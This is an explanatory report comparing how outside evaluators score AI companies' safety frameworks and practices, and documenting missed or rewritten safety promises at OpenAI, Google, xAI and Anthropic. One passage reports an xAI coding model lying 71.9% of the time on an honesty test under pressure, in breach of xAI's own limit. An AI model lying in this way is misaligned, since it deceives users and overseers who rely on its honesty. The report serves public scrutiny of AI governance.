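All twelve companies scored zero on a few criteria. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, expressed the risk it would accept as a severity multiplied by a probability, or explained why it might accept more risk than a nuclear operator would. No company scored above 10% on searching for unknown kinds of danger, or on setting a number that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as the maximum share of attacks that may get past them. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. For these measures, companies mostly described research they hoped to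 do.

Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Most scored at least 50%, and six scored 75%. But these procedures usually leave the final decision to the company's own leaders. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

The study also shows how much METR's yes-or-no table can leave out. METR counted xAI's framework as having conditions for halting a release, but Stelling and colleagues quote xAI as saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". They also found more of the clauses about rivals that had annoyed Johnston. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached equally dangerous capabilities without comparable protection, although it would then press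 the US government to act. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's might never reach it. If several companies tie their standards to their rivals' in this way, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum argues, by contrast, that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful competitors.

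### Scoring a company's tolerance for risk

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has defined the most risk it will accept in every area it covers. A company can pass without using numbers, for example by describing a scenario it regards as intolerable.

Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve. For each area of risk, its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, so an outsider can at least tell what kind of event Meta has in mind.

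xAI was more precise and scored lower. It set its limit for misuse at over a hundred deaths, or damage above $1 billion, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. But it gave no limit for loss of control, which its framework also covers, and the criterion asks for all risks. It got 50%.

Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its thresholds mark the point where a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", but its framework doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". For models that act against their developers' intentions, DeepMind explicitly declined to say what it would accept, because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

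These scores seem fair for what the criterion measures, although 75% looks generous for Meta, which never said how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped. SaferAI covers that in two other criteria. Meta scored 10% on the first, which is for attaching a probability to each scenario, and zero on the second, which is for setting a fully numerical limit. As an example of such a limit, the researchers suggest less than a 1% chance each year of more than $500 million in damage.

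The example also shows that the ranking should be given little weight. This criterion is worth about 2.3% of the total under SaferAI's weights, so scoring 75% to DeepMind's 10% gives Meta an advantage of roughly one and a half points. Meta leads DeepMind by one point in the main table. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers companies' safety work more broadly, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues don't consider this a contradiction, because they graded only what companies had written in their frameworks, and DeepMind's wording left it more discretion.

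### What companies could copy from each other

A company that adopted the best-scoring passage on each criterion from among the twelve frameworks would score 51%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling. Anthropic would gain 17 points by doing so, the median company 33 and Cohere 43.

The largest share of the improvement would come from governance, where the median score is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. The ceiling is 54% for risk treatment and 47% for risk identification. Even a company that copied everything its rivals had written would score only 28% on risk analysis, where the median is 17%.

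The researchers suggest that this is because companies haven't adopted governance practices that already exist, while the risk analysis methods they need may not exist yet. Banks have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could adopt them now. But nobody has a settled method for estimating how likely a model is to help someone cause a pandemic.

Some of the best passages come from companies few people consider leaders in safety. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk. Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Amazon writes nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses.

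Leading developers may have some excuse for promising less. A company whose models are well behind the frontier may never have to do the difficult things in its framework, so it can more easily promise them. The ceiling shows that some company was willing to write each passage down, but not that any company has carried all of them out, or that what works for a chip maker would work for OpenAI.

### Is the comparison with nuclear power fair?

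Nuclear power and aviation developed their safety rules over decades, partly in response to accidents. AI companies have been writing safety frameworks only since 2023, so it may seem unreasonable to grade them against the same standard, on which the best scored 34%. Cohere makes a similar argument in its own framework, which leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because the company considers the research on how likely they are too immature.

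Stelling and colleagues concede much of this. They call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose the standard anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries. They also argue that the industry's youth is a reason to plan ahead. Airlines could learn from crashes, but some of the harms AI developers worry about might be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first one.

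The reply is convincing about governance, because a board committee on risk requires no scientific breakthrough and several companies already have something like one. It's less convincing about risk analysis. If nobody knows how to calculate a probability, a company that refuses to publish one may be honest, and a company that publishes one anyway could score higher for a number it made up. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than as absolute measures.

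The objection matters less for judging whether companies kept their word, because SaferAI wasn't scoring the Seoul promise. No signatory promised a chief risk officer or an internal audit department, and Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it kept a third of its commitments. But some of the criteria overlap with the Seoul text, most clearly on the promise to say how much risk would be intolerable. A critic could find the results there disappointing without any comparison to nuclear power, since on setting a risk tolerance as a whole, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and every other company below 10%.

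Companies also argue that frameworks should be flexible because they are still learning, and a rigid rule written too early could make them worse at judging risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague and changeable documents may suit a company that is working out its own methods, but find them much less suitable for holding a company to account. In Seoul, the companies agreed to "demonstrate" how they were meeting their commitments by publishing a framework, which is difficult to do for outsiders if the framework leaves the important decisions open.

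### Whether companies follow their frameworks

SaferAI took every framework at face value, so it would score a company with careful staff and a short document too low, and a company with a good document that it doesn't follow too high. The researchers say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

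Outsiders can detect some breaches, mostly where a company has promised to publish something. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card. But usually only a company's staff, and anyone else it chooses to give access, can see whether it tested a model as thoroughly as it said it would or protected the weights as described.

A few companies have promised outside reviews. G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic committed to an outside review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on its safeguards and sent it to the right people, but not that the safeguards worked. No company promised to let evaluators publish freely, so an unfavourable finding might never become public.

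The pause commitment is the hardest to check. When a company releases a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing that it regarded as crossing a threshold, or crossed one and carried on, unless it has set a clear threshold and published its test results. If the threshold is as vague as "heightened risk of severe harm", even someone with all the results might not be able to tell.

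## How are whole companies graded, and how far can the grades be trusted?

A company could write a good safety framework and still skimp on testing, lobby against safety laws or punish employees who raise concerns. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024, tries to grade the whole company. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

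Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition, and the gap between them and the rest is probably real. The grades are much less reliable for separating close competitors or showing small changes over time.

### From evidence to grades

The institute's staff first choose the companies. For 2026 they considered who had the best models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and who was still investing in frontier systems. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but they kept the company for one more edition.

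They then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers before release;
- current harms (9), such as results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks (4), which are SaferAI's four dimensions of risk management;
- existential safety (4), such as plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
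- governance and accountability (4), such as the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers;
- information sharing (10), such as incident reports, the voluntary commitments it has signed and its stance on AI laws.

The evidence for 2026 ran up to 3 June and came from companies' own publications, benchmark results, news reports and outside research. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they use their own models internally and their financial ties to their outside testers.

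Seven volunteer reviewers, mostly academics, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), in each domain that suited their expertise. They had no formula for weighting the indicators, so a reviewer could decide that one mattered more than all the others in its domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then the six domain scores to get the overall score.

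Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up about 4.2% of the total, and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%.

### Checking Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six letters for 2026 average 2.55 points, but its published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding.

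The 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition also gave the unrounded scores, which show that the institute rounds down. OpenAI's 2.2 for risk assessment became a C (2.0), although a C+ (2.3) was closer. Anthropic's unrounded scores in that edition were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7. They average 2.64, the overall score the institute published, while the letter grades alone would have averaged 2.57.

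If the institute rounded the same way in 2026, each of Anthropic's letters could stand for any score from its own value up to just below the next letter's:

| Domain | Letter | Lowest possible score | Just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 | 3.3 |
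| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | | 2.55 | 2.90 |

The published 2.66 is inside that range. The other eight companies' overall scores also fit their letter grades, so nothing suggests an arithmetic mistake or a hidden weighting.

Rounding down can make a tiny change look important, though. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade dropped from C+ to C. The 2026 report's table gives OpenAI a C, which is correct under the rounding rule, but the text beside it says C+.

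### The results for 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
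| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety was the weakest domain, with six Fs and nothing above a D+. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for the systems they were trying to build. Those three scored higher than the rest mainly because they had published more safety research and done more to support outside researchers.

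In risk assessment, the panel credited the top three companies for documented tests and work with outside testers, but found gaps at all three. No company had run a human uplift trial, like Northlake's test with biology graduates, on the flagship model the institute examined. Anthropic had run one in 2025, and reviewers had praised it as the only company to do so. Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing fitted with its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

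xAI's F for current harms followed reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. In governance, the panel noted that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

These grades cover much more than promises. Mistral's F in existential safety means that reviewers saw no serious plan for controlling very advanced AI, whether or not Mistral had ever promised one. Signing a promise can even help a little without much action behind it. Four companies had no safety framework, and the institute says that any credit they received in that domain came from signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". (Elsewhere it says that dedicated safety teams also helped Z.ai and Alibaba.)

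### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute's first index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The institute has added one company in each edition since.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
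| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The six companies that appear in every edition averaged 1.25 in the first, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. Much of the early rise may come from changes to the Index rather than real improvement. Anthropic gained 0.51 points between the first two editions, and about 0.4 of that came from a jump from D+ to A- in a single domain. The institute had renamed that domain from "transparency and communication" to "information sharing", and had cut the full list of indicators from 42 to 33.

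The last two editions are easier to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in 2026, and only Meta improved. The top three declined only slightly, by at most 0.07 points.

DeepSeek's score almost tripled in less than five months and then fell by more than half, which is hard to explain. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with helping to set safety standards and said its employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI. These improvements probably don't justify the whole increase. The panel had also gained two members, and it changed again before the next edition.

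### How much depends on the reviewers

The institute keeps the reviewers' individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek changed or the panel did. They also can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D. Wang and colleagues at least reported how often their two scorers agreed about the White House commitments.

With so few reviewers, one person's grade can noticeably change a company's overall score. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one changed a company's mark from C to F, its overall score would fall by about 0.05. That is more than OpenAI's decline between the last two editions, and several times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. If only four reviewers graded the domain, the score would fall by 0.08.

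Grades also depend on the choice of weights. For the July 2025 edition, SaferAI supplied the analysis of safety frameworks and the panel graded it. One reviewer gave extra weight to risk treatment and governance, because if nobody in a company has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". That weighting is reasonable, but it can reverse a ranking. In SaferAI's published scores, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point when all four dimensions count equally, but DeepMind leads by a point and a half when only treatment and governance count.

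The Future of Life Institute says this flexibility lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, but concedes that it may introduce inconsistencies. It publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so anyone can check the facts or regrade the companies. It could also publish the range of marks in each domain without naming the reviewers.

### Evidence that nobody can verify

The institute acknowledges that it has to trust companies' official reports, and that it often can't tell whether a company has done little or just hasn't disclosed its work. It therefore doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights. That seems fairer than giving a zero to a company that discloses nothing, but it leaves one of the most important White House commitments out of the Index.

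The Index uses journalism and court cases as well as company documents, which is one advantage it has over SaferAI's ratings and the White House study. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

However, some of this evidence consists of allegations. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. The institute notes that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had all sought defence partnerships. If reviewers didn't consider the same evidence for those companies, their grades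 for current harms aren't fully comparable with Anthropic's.

### Evaluators with a cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. In February 2026, five months before the latest edition, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules at state and federal level. Axios noted that the institute has a long record of advocacy and that several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI.

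The institute responds that independent experts do all the grading. In 2024 it chose mostly academics to reduce conflicts of interest, and it says it selected later panels for their expertise and lack of such conflicts. But its staff choose the reviewers, companies, indicators and evidence.

The institute's influence is clearest in information sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. The institute lists that statement among its projects. A company can have good reasons to reject the ban and still test its models carefully, so this indicator measures agreement with the institute more than safety.

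In practice it seems to matter little. If all indicators were weighted equally, the two would make up about 3% of the total. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, according to the institute's press release (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), but Z.ai still got only a D for information sharing in 2026. The institute should drop the indicator anyway, because it gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the rest.

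Sneha Revanur, who has served on all four panels, is a harder case. She founded and leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators is how companies have tried to influence AI safety laws. In July 2025 the panel gave that indicator significant weight and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against the European Union's AI Act and against state bills in California and New York.

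Revanur campaigns for AI laws, so she has a stake in how the public sees companies that oppose them. She has no obvious financial interest in any company's grade, and strong opinions about regulation don't disqualify an expert. Because reviewers skip some domains and their marks are confidential, outsiders can't know whether she graded the domain that covers lobbying. The institute acknowledges in general terms that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. It could address this problem by having campaigners sit out that domain.

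Such a bias would probably lower every company's grade, or penalise the companies that fight regulation. It wouldn't easily explain why Mistral has no safety framework or why xAI left gaps in its tests. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the grades themselves than on the ranking. Someone less worried about existential risk might give Anthropic a B and still rank it above Meta.

Other evaluators have connections to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write G42's framework before scoring it. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on a rival index of company transparency, took a job at Google in October 2025. The index's team disclosed the move, said it had finalised all the scores beforehand, and had a colleague review his work independently.

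### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, so customers can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Preventing this is very difficult once users have the model's weights. In 2025 the panel criticised Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek for releasing their models' weights, but recognised that people who run a model on their own computers get the best privacy. No indicator directly rewards a company for spreading control of AI more widely, and the institute lists concentration of power among the harms that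 its benchmarks miss.

But this can't explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral had no safety framework, although it had promised one in Seoul, and it didn't answer the survey. A company that releases its weights can still adopt a framework, answer the survey, and set up a way for employees to report concerns. Z.ai and Alibaba have also released model weights, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

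### Are Chinese companies at a disadvantage?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute called its own grading method "rather Western-centric". Companies score better on many indicators if they regulate themselves and publish the details, which is less common in China. Chinese companies also have less reason to make voluntary promises, since they must comply with binding rules on generative AI. A public chatbot there must pass a government-supervised security assessment, and companies that break the rules can be fined or lose a licence. The institute's staff may also have missed some documents in Chinese.

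The institute responded by giving reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. The 2026 panel also included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers seem to have used the summary, because the report says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation. But the report also calls leaving existential safety to government guidance "complete passivity".

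This is awkward for an index whose publisher wants governments to set binding rules, but the criticism is fair, within limits. According to the institute's summary, no binding Chinese rule explicitly covers the severe risks of frontier models or specifies how companies should assess them. A company that only obeys the law may therefore not test for those risks. Chinese companies' low grades are more convincing in risk assessment, which depends on whether a company has done certain tests, than in governance or information sharing, where cultural or legal differences may explain some of the gap.

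### Other evaluators' rankings

Three other evaluators graded some of the same companies in 2025. If the Index mostly reflected one panel's opinions, these evaluators should rank the companies differently.

SaferAI graded only the text of companies' safety frameworks. On the website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman lists actions that companies could take to make AI safer and scores each company on them. His categories include planning for dangerous abilities and sharing information about risks. Stein-Perlman (2025) writes that he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe.

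The third is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers run with colleagues at other universities. Its 100 indicators cover what a company discloses about its main model, from the sources of its training data to how the model's use affects society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices and searched for the information themselves when a company didn't send one.

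Five companies appear in all four rankings. The table gives their order among those five, with scores where available.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | Stein-Perlman, July 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.08) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) | 2 |
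| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) | 5 |
| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) | 4 |

All four put Anthropic first, and only SaferAI, which looked at nothing but frameworks, has Meta ahead of one of the other top three.

Whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranks higher depends on what the evaluator values. On AI Lab Watch, DeepMind scored 26% for planning and OpenAI scored zero, but OpenAI scored 32% for sharing information about risks and DeepMind scored 13%. An evaluator who cared less about planning might have ranked OpenAI second.

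xAI produced the sharpest disagreement. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it a C for information sharing, the same as Google DeepMind. Wan and colleagues put it joint last, with 14 points out of 100. The two indexes measured different kinds of openness. xAI had answered the institute's survey and published some of the standing instructions that steer its chatbot, and the institute gives credit for both. It didn't prepare a report for the transparency index, where many of the points are for details of training data, computing power and how people use the model.

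IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest in the history of that index, but a high score doesn't mean that a company is safe either, because a company can openly describe weak safeguards.

The agreement about Anthropic is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these evaluations aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its domains, and AI Lab Watch's record of published research for part of another. The transparency index is the most useful check because its method and most of its questions are different. It still ranks Anthropic above the other four.

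Stein-Perlman is unusually frank about how little a precise score means. When he launched a new version of his scorecard, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that "I don't feel great about the numbers" and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. The same could be said of the AI Safety Index, whose published evidence is more informative than its letter grades.

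### Have the grades changed what companies do?

When the Future of Life Institute published the first edition, it quoted panel member Yoshua Bengio as saying that such evaluations could "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". The grades do attract publicity. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, described the December 2025 results as a report card that companies wouldn't want to put on the fridge.

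Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, points to the survey as evidence that companies care. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December and five of nine in 2026. The important additions were Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which took part in December after ignoring the previous survey. Meta joined in 2026, but xAI stopped answering. Tegmark, who is not a neutral judge, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies.

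Answering a survey takes little effort and earns credit in the Index, so it shows that some companies care about their grade but not that they have made their models safer. Survey responses may also explain part of the changes in score. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from D- to D+ in information sharing, while xAI fell from C to D.

Whistleblowing policies are better evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. By December, Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it, and it did so by the next edition. We would expect this if the Index worked, but Anthropic may have had other reasons to publish, and a year after the advice, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not followed it. OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists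 revealed that it had restricted what former employees could say.

There is little sign that grading has had any effect on the matters the institute considers most important. Anthropic's grade for existential safety is still the D+ it received in 2024. Praise for its uplift trial didn't lead other companies to run one on their flagship models, or Anthropic to repeat it on the model the institute examined in 2026.

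The transparency index offers clearer evidence that scoring can change companies' behavior, and that the effect may not last. Its first edition, in October 2023, gave ten companies an average of 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. They probably wouldn't have released so much at that time if nobody had asked.

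In 2025 the average fell to just under 41. The researchers had substantially revised the indicators, which may explain some of the drop, but companies had also become less cooperative. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but it didn't in 2025.

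Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of their list. They suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public grades may push the worst performers to catch up with their rivals, but they give the leaders little reason to improve. The top score in the AI Safety Index has hardly changed since July 2025.

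## Which safety promises were missed or rewritten?

The cases advocates cite most often include an OpenAI research team that never got the computing power the company had announced for it, a safety report that Google published weeks after releasing the model, and a framework that xAI finished six months late. Few of these cases are outright breaches. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, the strongest any company had made. It did so by revising its own policy, which broke no rule.

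### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It announced it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". (Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models.)

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised 20% of computing power. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using its promised share. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at around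 1% to 2% in 2026, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The pledge was also vague. Quartz reported that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, OpenAI never established whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. Even the smaller reading would have given the team 5% in its first year, well above the New Yorker's figure, if both percentages refer to the same total.

OpenAI later described the pledge, in a 2024 letter to US senators, as a commitment to AI safety in general and not to Superalignment. On that reading, work by other teams counts, and OpenAI may still have time to reach 20%. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the words "this effort" in an announcement about a new team. The evidence about the amounts comes mostly from unnamed sources, but it is consistent, and it seems fair to call the pledge a broken promise.

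### Google's late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the White House to publish a report on every significant new model, and in Seoul to be open about how it was managing severe risks. When reporters asked, Google said the release was "experimental" and the card would come when the model was generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller technical report at the end of the month.

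In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to define what it counts as deployment, set dates for publishing its safety reports, and name the outsiders who test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outsiders.

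Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a report on a particular model, so the report was late rather than missing. Google's explanation is still weak because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it. A company that chooses its own labels can also postpone a report indefinitely. The definition of deployment that the letter requests would prevent that.

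A similar dispute arose in 2026. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

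Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on the unannounced model all along. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, and an existing model can score higher by reasoning for longer. Still, the framework covers any material increase in performance, and this was surely one. If Google did the further evaluations, it may have kept the promise to test, but the public couldn't see the results.

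### xAI's deadlines and its limit on lying

xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The draft it published that month consisted largely of placeholders. xAI then gave itself about three more months and missed that deadline as well. The fuller version appeared in August, so xAI kept the promise six months late.

That version included a numerical limit that outsiders could check, which is rare. Gallagher reports that xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

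Gallagher answers that the limit exists to guard against loss of control, and that this risk is arguably greater for a model that acts on a computer by itself. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework, which it had finished a week earlier. This is the closest case here to a plain breach of a safety framework. Outsiders could spot it only because xAI had set a precise limit and published the score. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

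### OpenAI's ambiguous safeguard

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

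According to Gallagher, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods. OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but said it had no robust way to test for it. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

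Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release. By then California law required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the dispute is also legal. OpenAI appears to have broken its promise and afterwards explained the breach as a drafting error.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, the company must have a matching set of safeguards in place. These sets, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), get stricter as the dangers grow. In its 2023 announcement of the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

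The company relaxed several smaller rules before it removed that one. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and others weren't designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic may well have had good reasons for loosening rules it had failed to meet, and few companies publish their own breaches at all.

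The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists two further changes. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided they didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said the dangers ASL-3 addresses are more likely to come from many people getting around a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model.

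Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It mainly changed what happens when safeguards aren't ready and what Anthropic will do if its rivals are less careful.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If security isn't ready | "we will pause training" of equally or more capable models | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
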